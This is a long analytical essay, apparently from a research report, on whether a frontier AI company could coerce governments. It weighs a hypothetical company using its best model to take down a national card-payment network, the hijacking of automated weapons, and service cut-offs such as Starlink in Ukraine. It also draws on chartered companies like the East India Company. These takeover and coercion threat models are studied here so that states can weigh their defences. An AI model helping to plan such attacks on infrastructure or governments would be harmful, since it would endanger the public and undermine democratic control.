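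The rare concessions up to 2014 usually followed American operations, according to The IT Law Wiki's summary of an earlier paper by the same three researchers. The countries that gave in were also facing American sanctions and the American armed forces, and an AI company has neither. A company with better AI might still do as well if the United States won these concessions simply because it had the best hackers.

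Criminals often use hacking to compel people. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand money, and victims paid them more than $1 billion in 2023, by one widely cited estimate. But the victims are mostly companies, and the demands are small compared with what they would lose by refusing. Governments have more reason to refuse. In April 2022 a gang called Conti disabled the Costa Rican finance ministry's tax and customs systems and demanded $10 million. When the government would not pay, the gang doubled its demand and said it was determined to overthrow it. Costa Rica's new president declared a national emergency and still refused. The tax systems were down for weeks, which hurt exporters and delayed salaries, but the gang broke up within about two months.

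### Why the threats are hard to make credible

Theorists of coercion usually say that a coercer must communicate what it wants, make defiance worse for the target than compliance, convince the target that the threat is real, and assure it that the coercion will stop if it complies. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan applied each of these four requirements to cyberspace, as Passchier (2020) explains in a Dutch military journal.

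Hackers have trouble with all four. An anonymous attacker can hardly negotiate. Most of the damage is modest and reversible, so a government may prefer to put up with it. A hacker who describes an attack in advance tells the victim which route to close, which makes the threat hard to prove. Borghard, under the name Erica Lonergan, repeated several of these points in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2023). *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, by Borghard and Lonergan, adds that a hacking capability may not exist when someone wants it, and that its effects are uncertain.

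*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that a target needs to believe it will be left alone if it complies. Giving that assurance is a problem for every coercer, but especially for a hacker, who can't easily prove that he has left a network in the way a bomber can by flying home.

Lonergan and Poznansky also warned against holding hacking to too high a standard. Economic sanctions and bombing often fail to change governments' behaviour as well, but leaders use them because they lack better options. An AI company's leaders might reason the same way. But a state whose cyber threat fails still has sanctions and armed forces, while a company would have revealed itself as an enemy with nothing stronger to use.

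### Would much stronger AI change the findings?

The researchers scored each incident for severity from one to ten, where ten means the attack directly caused mass death. None of the 433 scored above six, so the data are poor evidence of how a government would react to an attack far worse than any before 2020. Stronger AI might make such an attack possible.

AI would help most by making threats more credible. A hacker with one secret way into a power grid loses it by proving it exists, because the victim can then fix the flaw. A company whose models could easily find such flaws might reveal one and still have plenty left. It might also prepare an attack when it needed one. GPT-6.2 Astra's 15 hours in a simulation do not prove that a model could do this against a real power grid, but Borghard and Lonergan's point about missing capabilities is weaker now than when they made it. Damage would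 also be harder to reverse if a model kept breaking back in during repairs.

Defenders also have AI. Martin reported in September 2026 that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and that attacks had not yet risen to match. The NCSC's Dave Chismon nevertheless argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could. By November the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but it said none exploited new weaknesses (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers mostly used cheap open models, so their attacks are weak evidence of what a frontier company could do with its best unreleased model.

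Better hacking would not help a company reassure a government that giving in would end the demands, and it might make this harder. A government that gave in to a company with an endless supply of secret software flaws could expect another demand the following year, so it would have a strong reason to stall while it worked out how to shut the company down. The old finding that hacking seldom compels governments probably still holds for ambitious demands, but it is less certain than the dataset's percentages suggest.

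### Shutting down a payment network

Suppose a government is about to require a licence for training large AI models. A frontier AI company uses its best model to disable the country's biggest card payment network, hoping to make the government drop the rule.

The company first has to decide whether to admit what it has done. A ransomware gang can stay anonymous because its victims can pay into an anonymous account, but a cancelled regulation benefits known companies, and only a few of them train large models. If the company makes its demand openly, it confesses to a serious crime. If it uses a false name, it is still one of a handful of suspects. If it makes no demand, officials have no reason to connect the outage with the regulation, which then goes ahead.

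Investigators could get a warrant for the company's own records and question its staff, so they would not have to rely on traces in the payment network, which a very capable model might hide or make look like another country's work. AI would help the company keep the operation secret, because a model could do work that once needed a team of hackers, and perhaps only two or three people would have to know. But someone would have to give the order, and other engineers might notice what the computers were doing. A foreign government or a rival might also frame the company, so officials would want solid proof before they charged anyone, though they could search its offices with much less.

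Meanwhile, people would still need to buy food. In June 2018 a hardware failure at Visa stopped about 5 million card payments across Europe over roughly ten hours, and people used cash or other cards. An outage caused by a deliberate attack could last much longer. In February 2024 criminals disabled Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of American medicine, and its main systems took weeks to recover. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a ransom of $22 million. The federal government kept hospitals and doctors going by advancing them some of the money it owed. A government could respond similarly to a long card outage, for example by getting banks to hand out more cash and extend credit. An outage of several weeks would still do great harm, and ministers would come under heavy pressure to end it.

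Ministers could end the attack by giving in, but they could also act against the company. The law that forbids companies to hack back would also cover this attack. It allows up to ten years in prison for deliberate damage, and longer if anyone was hurt. American law can also treat such an attack as terrorism if it is meant to coerce the government.

States have responded to hacking with diplomatic and military action. After Iran launched destructive cyberattacks on Albania in 2022, Albania expelled Iran's diplomats and considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause. In 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. Albania could not arrest the people responsible because they were in Iran. If an AI company attacked the country it operates in, the police could arrest its managers and engineers, because they live there and the police know where they work.

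The company's best hope would be to threaten something worse if anyone was arrested. Officials might then hesitate, as police do when a gunman holds hostages, and the chief executive might stay free for some days. Officials might also suspend the regulation to restore the network. But parliament could bring the regulation back once engineers had secured the network, so the company would have to maintain its threat indefinitely. Meanwhile, the government would find the company's servers, cut their power and arrest whoever could restart the attack. Data centres abroad would make this harder, but the government could ask their host governments for help, and few would want to shelter a company that had just shut down another country's shops.

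Arrests could start with junior staff. An engineer facing decades in prison would have a strong reason to tell prosecutors how the attack worked and who had ordered it. The company could offer her money or a good lawyer, but it could not get her out of prison.

### Taking over someone else's weapons

Hacking would come closest to force if it gave a company command of armed machines. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups argues that hacking will matter more as armed forces become automated, because an attacker who controls the machines no longer has to persuade soldiers. Armed forces could defend against this by using the same AI to find flaws first, keeping weapons off public networks, and buying them from several suppliers so that one flaw would not expose them all.

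It is hard to predict which side would win. Defenders have to protect every system, but they can inspect their own code and choose what to connect. Armed forces do not always take simple precautions, however. In 2009 the American military admitted that insurgents in Iraq had intercepted unencrypted video from its drones. The insurgents could watch the video but could not steer the aircraft.

Even a hacker who could steer a captured drone would soon need fuel, ammunition and repairs for it. Air force ground crews provide these, and their commanders could tell them to stop.

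## Can a state's dependence on a company, or the company's money, do the work of force?

A company can put pressure on an air force by refusing service, much as ground crews could stop a hacker by refusing to fuel a captured drone. Modern armies buy satellite links, cloud storage and AI models from private suppliers, who can often switch them off remotely. Refusing service is usually legal, or at worst a breach of contract, so a company could try it without risking a police raid.

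### Bremmer, Walt and Drezner

Political scientists were arguing about this kind of power before frontier AI companies had much of it. In 2021 Ian Bremmer, who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, wrote in Foreign Affairs that the world was becoming "technopolar". He explained in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, a summary of the essay, that the largest technology companies own the infrastructure that societies run on, which gives them a kind of sovereignty over digital space. His main example was how companies responded to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google banned Parler, a social network that rioters had used, all without a government telling them to. Bremmer conceded that servers, money and employees are all on some state's territory, so states can restrain the companies if they choose to.

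Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied that November that states would probably prevail over big tech companies. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) gives extracts from his column. He wrote that people turn to their government in an emergency, not to the head of Apple, and that companies have limited liability and other privileges because governments grant them. The Chinese company Huawei could not get the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales. He added that states control the legitimate use of force, and that citizens of nearly every country will fight when their state asks them to.

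Bremmer and Walt disagree less than it seems from their headlines. Bremmer mostly described who makes decisions in ordinary times, while Walt predicted who would win a direct conflict. Trump's case fits both views, since he lost his social media accounts but kept command of the American armed forces for almost two more weeks.

Bremmer later changed his account. In 2021 he had described three possible futures, in which companies won control of digital space, states took it back, or companies replaced states. Bremmer (2025), in *The Technopolar Paradox*, wrote that none of these had quite happened. China's government had subdued its technology companies, while in the United States state and corporate power were merging. AI and rockets need government support, so technology leaders who had once hoped to escape the state now wanted to capture it. He described Musk's role in Washington as a "leveraged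 buyout". This revision supports much of Walt's argument. If company leaders get their power through the government, they are borrowing the state's force and have not found a replacement for it.

In *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*, Daniel Drezner of Tufts University called it "bonkers" to think of technology companies as states. In 2022 China and the United States were both tightening their control over the industry, and Musk was trying not to anger any government he couldn't safely ignore. Drezner thought people underestimated how much capital depends on the state, the reverse of the dependence that Marxists talk about. He added in *Oligarchic sovereignty* (2025), a collection by Atal, Taggart and colleagues, that none of the world's ten largest companies by market value in 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, while eight of the ten largest economies were. These figures are less reassuring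 than they look, because a company could do a great deal of harm in five years at the top.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX sent Ukraine terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service, within days of the Russian invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian troops came to rely on them to talk to each other, fly drones and aim artillery. The terminals work only as long as SpaceX carries their signal. SpaceX therefore has vendor control, the power a supplier keeps over a system after a customer has installed it.

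The first known Starlink shutdown over a battlefield happened around 30 September 2022, according to a Reuters investigation that appeared in Daily Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk had a senior engineer cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. At least a hundred terminals lost service. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and a Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav failed as a result. The three people thought Musk feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a nuclear attack. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not name any errors. Ukraine still retook Beryslav and Kherson within weeks.

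A better-known incident that September concerned Crimea, which Russia had annexed. Musk's biographer first wrote that Musk had switched off coverage there to stop a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships at the port of Sevastopol. Musk replied that there had never been any coverage and that he had refused a request to turn it on. The biographer conceded that his account was flawed. Ukrainian sea drones attacked the port that October.

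The Pentagon had little control over any of this. "It wasn't like we could hold him in breach of contract or something," a senior official recalled, in a passage quoted in Erin Lockwood's essay for Atal and colleagues. SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023) reported that by June 2023 the Pentagon had a contract to buy Starlink service for Ukraine.

In early February 2026 SpaceX used the same power against Russia. Russian troops had been using Starlink without permission and had begun fitting terminals to drones to extend the drones' range. According to Kolomychenko (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, SpaceX agreed with Ukraine to cut off every terminal in the country that was not on a Ukrainian register. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that this quickly weakened Russian strikes on Ukrainian supply lines, but Kolomychenko thought Russia could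 find substitutes.

Restrictions on satellite service disrupted Ukraine's military again in October 2026. By then its drones and vehicles depended on Starshield, a military-grade version of Starlink. One night, without warning, new restrictions limited how fast a terminal could move without losing its connection, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. Troops had to cancel combat missions. Within days the connection worked at up to 160 kilometres per hour, still too slow for some of the drones Ukraine uses to intercept Russian attacks. Averre (2026), in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, described some of the best interceptors as practically useless for much of the month. Full speed returned on 24 October, as Zoria reported in *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday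 morning* (2026).

Accounts conflict over who ordered the limits. Two American officials and one Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). Murdoch's *Musk pushed Trump to slow Starlink in Ukraine* (2026) recounts a Telegraph report that Musk had pressed Trump to restrict the service. Trump denied that the White House was involved, and sources told both The Wall Street Journal and CBS News that the decision was Musk's, according to *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*. Musk blamed Washington for ten days, then wrote on 24 October that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using it for offensive drone strikes, and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole". Ukrainian officials dispute that. His explanation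 would make more sense for the civilian network than for a military-grade one.

Most of these accounts can be reconciled if Musk wanted the limits and someone in the White House agreed to them. SpaceX did not defy the American government in any of them. The episode is therefore good evidence that a company can hobble a foreign army that depends on it, but poor evidence about what would happen if it tried this on its own country's army.

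Ukraine and its allies responded by looking for other suppliers. On 22 October Ukraine's defence ministry agreed to explore a new satellite network with two Finnish companies, whose first satellites should launch in 2028, according to *Ukraine's Starlink woes spur Europe to look for non-Musk alternatives* (Novelly and Demarest, 2026). Canada is supporting its own network with a C$2.3 billion contract, according to *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026). *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) reports that by December other NATO members also wanted their own systems.

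None of this will replace Starlink soon. SpaceX has more than 11,000 satellites, and its nearest competitor, the French company Eutelsat, has just over 600. Eutelsat's terminals can cost $10,000, and even the portable military model weighs about nine kilograms. The European Union does not expect to launch the first satellites of its own network until 2029. Averre points out that a SpaceX rocket carried Ukraine's first test satellite into orbit in October 2026.

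### What refusing service can achieve

Refusing service avoids several of the problems that make hacking a poor way to compel governments. A company can make its demand openly, prove that it is serious by turning the service off for an hour, and restore it as soon as the government gives in. It can also apply pressure by degrees, as with the speed limit on Ukraine's terminals. Alina Utrata, another contributor to Atal and colleagues, argues that this differs from lobbying because the company does not have to persuade any official to do anything, and Musk could "simply (and perhaps literally) press a button".

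But shutting off a service can only stop things. Musk's 2022 order disrupted an encirclement, but it gave him no way to send the same soldiers to another town or have them police Kherson afterwards.

Whether a government gives in depends largely on how long it would take to replace the service. Suppose an outage costs a government $100 million a day and a replacement takes 30 days. Refusing the company's demand would cost $3 billion, so the government should refuse unless giving in would cost less. If a rival could take over in two days, refusing would cost only $200 million. The government also has to consider later demands. A single $1 billion concession would be cheaper than a $3 billion outage, but if the government expects four such demands, it should refuse the first and replace the service. The threat therefore works best if the company uses it only once. Even a government that gave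 in would then start looking for another supplier.

Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli intelligence unit shows how the availability of rival suppliers can weaken a company's leverage over a state. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. By then, the Guardian reported, the unit had moved the data and was planning to put it on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the military's operations had not suffered. Microsoft did stop its products from being used in the surveillance, which may have been all it wanted.

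Companies have also refused service to get laws changed. In early 2021 Australia was about to make Google and Facebook pay news publishers. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine, but Microsoft publicly offered Bing as a replacement, and Google stayed. Facebook had no comparable rival. It blocked news in Australia for about a week, and the government amended the bill to make it easier for a platform to escape the strictest rules. Parliament still passed the law. When Facebook's owner, Meta, blocked news in Canada in 2023 over a similar law, the Canadian government put the law into effect anyway. Facebook's partial success in Australia is a case of compellence without force, though few Australians would have fought over the issue.

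A government can also shorten an outage by using force. It can seize a data centre, or order engineers to restore the service and arrest those who refuse. Taking over a complicated system is slower than seizing a warehouse because the government needs people who know how to run it, but most engineers would probably comply to avoid prison. The state also controls things the company needs. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) suggests that a government could cut AI companies off from state-backed electricity grids or restrict their supply of chips. Ukraine mostly lacked these options because SpaceX's engineers were in California.

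Musk has made such a threat against his own government, but he withdrew it within hours. In June 2025, during a quarrel in which Trump threatened the contracts of Musk's companies, Musk said that SpaceX would decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts to the space station. The threat alarmed lawyers at NASA, who felt they had to consider whether it counted as notice to end a contract. But the government could also hurt SpaceX badly. It had about $22 billion in contracts with the company, according to the Daily Asian Age article, and unlike SpaceX, it had police.

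A company might instead threaten to turn off its service if the police arrested its chief executive. But after the arrest, the staff would have to choose between carrying out the threat and staying out of prison, without their leader there to encourage them.

### If one company were far ahead

In the invented example, if rivals needed two years to provide a replacement, refusing the demand would cost $73 billion instead of $3 billion. In a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra explained how a society might come to depend this heavily on one AI company. Just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars, she wrote, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already have to use it to find and fix flaws fast enough. Auditors might need it to catch AI-run fraud, and police might need drones to prevent murders by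 drone. Eventually, every army would rely on AI to defend its country against other armies' AI.

According to Cotra, the top companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have been only a few months apart over the last couple of years. She worries about what happens if AI starts to do AI research and greatly speeds it up. If progress became ten times faster, for instance, a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of progress at the old rate. Everyone else's AI might then be too weak to defend against the leader's, and people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". The leader could also keep its best models to itself, and Cotra thinks it might use them to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

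For now, having several suppliers protects a state fairly well against dependence on one company. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, OpenAI accepted them. The two companies have also separately discovered weaknesses in cryptography, which suggests that their unreleased models are close in capability. A government that has a copy of a model on its own computers can usually keep running it after a dispute, whereas a Starlink terminal stops working as soon as the company cuts off service. But an old copy might be poor protection against a much newer model.

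Having several suppliers to choose from helps a country less if none of them is domestic. The leading Western AI companies are all American, and Segal suggests in *The AI Balance of Power* that they could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. The US government could also order them all to do so.

Cotra's argument doesn't address the period before the leading company becomes too strong to stop. A government's dependence on a company gives the company power over it only if the government cannot simply take what it needs. During that period, the state could still send police into the data centre to seize the chips and the model on them. An AI company would therefore have to build up its lead without alarming officials, or so fast that they had no time to act. Either is possible, because outsiders can't easily tell how good a company's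 unreleased models are.

Cotra proposes requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would check that they did both. Under the first rule, officials would know what models the leading company had and defenders would have access to the same tools, but that company would still be the only supplier. Cotra also considered keeping several companies level with one another, but a tighter race would leave them less time to make their models safe.

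### Money and users

Money can buy the goodwill of people who command force, but those people can withdraw it. Musk spent nearly $300 million on the 2024 American elections, and Trump rewarded him with great influence over federal agencies, which he lost within months when the two fell out. Money may also have helped Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, whom Trump pardoned in March 2025 after a jury had found him guilty of fraud. Milton and his wife had given more than $1.8 million to Trump's campaign, though nobody has shown that this was why Trump pardoned him. In both cases Trump was free to refuse. A company would find it harder to buy a whole government against its will. No company earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, while the American government alone spends about $7 trillion a year.

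Influence over users is even less reliable. The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argue that technology platforms get favourable policies because consumers are attached to them, but that this protection weakens when people start to think as citizens rather than consumers. In 2015 New York's mayor wanted to limit the number of Uber cars. Uber changed its app to show customers the long waits they could expect under the limit, and the city dropped the plan, but it imposed a limit three years later. In March 2024 TikTok urged its American users to phone Congress about a bill that would force its Chinese owner to sell it. So many called that they jammed the lines in some offices, but a House committee approved the bill that day by 50 votes to 0. Users have also done little to prevent arrests, such as that of Telegram's founder in France.

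### Lindblom's case that force is unnecessary

The Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom gave a reason to think that companies can get much of what they want without threatening anyone. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he pointed out that businesspeople in a market economy make decisions that matter to everyone, such as what to produce, where to build and how many people to employ. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it can't easily order one to invest, so it has to offer inducements such as low taxes, subsidies and mild regulation. Politicians lose office when jobs disappear, so they look after business without being bribed or asked. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. In a later article, he compared the market to a prison because it punishes unwelcome reforms automatically. Investors who dislike a new law invest less, and the economy slows.

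AI companies may be gaining an unusually strong position of this kind. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-military AI research in the 2025 financial year. A president who wants to stay ahead of China, or just to avoid a recession, has good reason not to upset the companies spending the money.

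This position can protect a company from prosecution. In 2012 the US Justice Department found that HSBC had failed to stop Mexican drug traffickers from laundering at least $881 million through it. The department let the bank pay $1.9 billion instead of prosecuting it, and no executive went to prison. A 2016 report by Republican staff of a House committee found that senior officials had overruled colleagues who wanted to prosecute, partly out of fear for the financial system. As far as anyone knows, HSBC made no threat. Officials worked out the danger for themselves, which makes this kind of power hard to see or outlaw.

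Critics of Lindblom replied that business often loses. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, pointed out that Congress had passed strict environmental and safety laws beginning in the late 1960s, over the objections of some of the country's largest companies. He thought business was strongest when people were worried about the economy, and weaker when they took growth for granted. On this view, AI companies would be stronger in a recession than in a boom, unless people blamed them for the recession.

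Lindblom's argument also fits business as a whole better than a single company with its own plans. Officials protect investment for its benefits, and a company that deliberately caused a crisis would give officials and most other businesses a reason to want it under control. HSBC, which was not trying to govern anyone, escaped prosecution but admitted what it had done and accepted an outside monitor.

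Depending on a company can also lead a government to take it over rather than give its leaders whatever they ask for. In October 2008 the Royal Bank of Scotland was close to running out of money, and Britain's economy could not do without it. The government bought a majority of the shares, and the chief executive, Fred Goodwin, lost his job.

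## What do the chartered companies that held armies show?

In 1858 the British government took India from the East India Company, a London trading firm that ruled about two thirds of the subcontinent with more than a quarter of a million soldiers. The government depended on the firm, as it later did on the Royal Bank of Scotland, which it rescued. The firm was a chartered company, a trading company to which a state gives a monopoly and often the right to raise troops, make war and govern territory. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei named it as a case of companies growing strong enough to "capture the state or adopt quasi-state characteristics". He argued that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI.

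The East India Company is the best evidence that a business can acquire coercive force on a large scale, because it began with a few watchmen.

### From watchmen to regiments

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on 31 December 1600 and gave it the sole right to English trade with Asia. According to Thomson's *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), a new charter in 1661 let it build forts, export weapons from England, try people living under its rule, and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers. It needed the king's permission to fight Christian rulers, but sometimes fought them without asking.

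For decades the company could do little with these rights against the Mughal Empire, the main power in India. The emperor ruled 100 million people and commanded hundreds of thousands of cavalrymen, according to *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020). The company did better by making deals with him than by fighting him. When it went to war with the Mughals in the late 1680s, it lost and had to pay a fine and ask the emperor's pardon before it could trade normally again.

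In those years most of the company's soldiers guarded warehouses. Of the 450 men who came from England to hold Bombay in 1662, barely 100 were alive a year later, according to *Evolution of the British Indian Army* (Yadav, 2024). The company therefore recruited people who already lived in India. Madras had 550 Indian auxiliaries by 1673, and in 1683 Bombay hired two 100-man companies of Rajputs, a north Indian warrior caste.

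Rivalry with France turned these guards into an army. In 1746 French forces that included companies of Indian troops captured Madras. France returned the town under a peace treaty, and in 1748 the company appointed Major Stringer Lawrence to command its soldiers. He drilled Indian recruits, known as sepoys, in the European way. The French and English companies then fought each other by backing rival Indian princes who sought to govern the Carnatic, the region around Madras. By 1756 the English company had about 10,000 sepoys there.

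Indian recruits were easy to find because India's rulers had long competed to hire soldiers. Yadav writes that Mughal armies often went months without wages, while the company paid regularly and later offered pensions. European recruits were much scarcer. Welsch explains in *The Company's Sword* (2022) that Parliament restricted the company's recruiting in Britain, where the king's army wanted the same men, and that this pushed the company to rely more on Indians.

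The East India Company won Bengal, India's richest province, partly through betrayal. At Plassey in June 1757, Robert Clive had about 3,000 men, about two thirds of them Indian soldiers, while Bengal's ruler had perhaps 50,000. But the ruler's bankers had turned against him, and one of his generals, Mir Jafar, had agreed to hold back his troops. Clive won, and the company made Mir Jafar the new ruler. At Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 company troops defeated nearly 40,000 men, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. The Mughal emperor was on the losing side, and in 1765 he granted the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

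The company could use those taxes to hire more soldiers. Clive expected a surplus of about £1.65 million a year. A private sepoy earned roughly 7 rupees a month, or less than £10 a year, so £100,000 would cover the wages of 10,000 men, though not their weapons, officers or transport. Those men could conquer another province, whose taxes would pay for still more. Indian rulers also paid the company to station troops in their territory for protection. A ruler who fell behind on the payments often had to hand over land instead, and he could hardly dismiss the troops because they kept him in power.

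The company grew large this way without becoming rich. By the end of the eighteenth century it was spending half its income on its armed forces, according to Cartwright's *The Armies of the East India Company*.

Historians' counts of the company's soldiers differ widely. Hodder Education Magazines, which publishes history for schools, gives 3,000 in 1750 and 260,000 by 1803, while Welsch gives just over 150,000 for 1805. Welsch's figure is more plausible, because Cartwright's numbers for 1823, after several more wars, total only about 237,000. The higher figure may include irregulars or allied troops. The early counts also conflict. Yadav gives 10,000 sepoys in the Carnatic alone in 1756, while Thomson gives 9,000 for the company's army in 1765.

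| Year | Soldiers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1673 | 550 Indian auxiliaries at Madras | Yadav |
| 1750 | 3,000 | Hodder Education Magazines |
| 1756 | About 10,000 sepoys in the Carnatic | Yadav |
| 1765 | About 9,000 sepoys | Thomson |
| 1782 | 100,000 sepoys | Thomson |
| 1803 | 260,000 | Hodder Education Magazines |
| 1805 | More than 150,000 | Welsch |
| 1823 | About 237,000 | Cartwright |
| 1857 | About 45,000 British and over 230,000 Indian | Cartwright |

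On any of these counts, the fastest growth came after the company began collecting Bengal's taxes.

### Why Britain allowed it

The company made money for the state. According to the National Army Museum, customs duties on its imports once supplied a tenth of the government's revenue. In 1767 Parliament also made it pay £400,000 a year in return for keeping Bengal's taxes. It also did much of the fighting against France in India, though the government spent heavily on the ships and regiments it sent to help.

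Some of the company's money went to politicians. In 1695 a parliamentary inquiry found that it had spent about £90,000 in one year on bribes and similar payments while trying to protect its charter. Thomson thinks it is unclear how far bribery explains why Parliament kept renewing the company's privileges. The company also gained influence legally, because many members of Parliament owned its shares and men who had made fortunes in India came home and bought seats in the House of Commons.

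The company also claimed its conquests as private property and pressured the king's officers to hand them over. In 1761 British forces captured Pondichéry, the main French town in India. The company's governor at Madras demanded it, but the army and navy commanders refused. The company then threatened to stop supplying the king's troops, and the government gave in. Starlink or Microsoft could make a similar threat to refuse service. The company's threat worked because the troops were thousands of miles from any other supplier, and a letter from London took about six months to reach them.

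### How Parliament took control

Bengal's taxes did not keep the company solvent. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed a large part of the province's population, military costs kept rising, and a credit crisis hit London in 1772. The company could not make its £400,000 payment and asked the government for help. The government lent it £1.4 million but also imposed the Regulating Act of 1773. The act created a governor-general and council for Bengal, named the first people to hold these posts, set up a royal court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their letters on civil and military affairs. The company complained that the government was interfering with its property. In Thomson's account, ministers answered that property itself exists for "the good of the community".

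The next attempt to control the East India Company came in 1783, when the politician Charles James Fox introduced a bill to put it under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The company campaigned against the bill, and King George III let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as an enemy. The House of Lords rejected it, and the king dismissed the government. The new prime minister, William Pitt, passed a milder law in 1784. It let the directors keep making appointments and running the trade, but it gave a Board of Control, made up of six of the king's advisers, power over the company's civil and military government. The board could write orders to India and have the company send them in the company's name.

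The company had about 100,000 sepoys by then, but it did not use them to resist the India Act, and it is hard to see how it could have. The soldiers were months away by sea, on a route the Royal Navy controlled. The directors lived in London, where a constable could arrest them, and the company sold its tea and kept its money there. Most of its officers had families in Britain and hoped to retire there. The company also needed Parliament to renew its monopoly and sometimes to lend it money.

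Later laws took away more of the East India Company's powers in stages. The Charter Act of 1813 ended its monopoly except for tea and trade with China, and declared the Crown sovereign over its territories. The act of 1833 made it stop trading, which left it only the job of governing India on Britain's behalf. In 1853 Parliament opened posts in the company's civil service to competitive examination. The company kept its army, and the right to appoint the army's European officers, until its rule in India ended.

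### An army its directors could not control

The East India Company's own soldiers caused it more trouble than Parliament feared they would cause. In 1683 the garrison at Bombay locked up the deputy governor, and its commander, Richard Keigwin, governed the town in the king's name. The king sent a warship, and Keigwin surrendered.

As the army grew, its British officers became harder to overrule. They gave the orders, though they made up only 1 or 2 percent of the force. In 1776 officers in Madras joined civilian officials in overthrowing the governor, Lord Pigot, who died in custody. In the 1790s the government planned to merge the company's troops into the British Army. The officers organised a lobby in London, and in 1796 garrisons across India mutinied. Welsch writes that ministers and directors gave up plans that had taken decades to develop.

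The officers went further in 1809, when over 90 percent of those in southern India mutinied against another governor, George Barlow. They seized forts and fought a battle with the king's cavalry. Barlow appealed directly to the sepoys, and the mutiny collapsed. But London later recalled Barlow, and the officers' influence grew. They mainly argued that only they could keep the Indian troops obedient. One of them, John Malcolm, wrote in 1830 that the army "is our safety and our danger".

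In May 1857 the sepoys rebelled. They resented their low pay, the bar on Indians becoming senior officers, and an obligation to serve overseas. The final provocation was a rifle cartridge greased with animal fat, which offended Hindus and Muslims because soldiers had to tear it open with their teeth. Cartwright reports that 45 of the 74 sepoy regiments in Bengal rebelled, and that many civilians and princes joined them. Britain put down the revolt with its own regiments, loyal Indian troops and Gurkhas from Nepal. By one estimate the fighting and the famines that followed killed as many as 800,000 Indians.

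Welsch argues that the revolt destroyed the officers' case for running India, because they had promised to prevent a revolt and failed. Parliament transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown in 1858. But many of the company's European soldiers protested that they had been transferred without being asked, and about 10,000 of them took their discharge.

The East India Company's command of its quarter of a million soldiers was therefore never secure. The directors in London paid for the army and in theory controlled it, but they depended on officers who could refuse their orders, and those officers depended on sepoys who could also refuse.

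### The Dutch company and the Jameson Raid

The Dutch East India Company armed itself much faster than the English one. Its 1602 charter let it sign treaties, build forts and fight defensive wars, and by 1612 it had spent almost a third of its starting capital on forts in the Moluccas, spice islands in what is now Indonesia. According to Phillips and Sharman, it had the strongest navy between the east coast of Africa and the Americas in the seventeenth century. It was also blunter about owning its conquests. Thomson recounts that in 1644 its directors told the Dutch parliament that the company could sell them to anyone, including the king of Spain.

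The Dutch East India Company had less need than the English company to lobby its government, because its directors largely were the government. A pamphlet of 1622 complained that shareholders who appealed to the town magistrates, the admiralty or the parliament found the same men sitting in all of them. So nobody in the Dutch Republic played the part that Parliament played in Britain. The company failed because it ran out of money. For most of the eighteenth century, governing its territories cost more than its trade brought in, and a war with Britain in the 1780s ruined it. The Dutch state took over its debts and possessions around 1800.

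The British South Africa Company came closer than either of these to overthrowing a neighbouring government. Britain chartered it in 1889 to colonise the land that became Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe and Zambia. Its founder, Cecil Rhodes, had made his fortune in diamonds and became prime minister of the British Cape Colony in 1890. In 1893 the company's own mounted police and a force of volunteers used machine guns to conquer the Ndebele kingdom.

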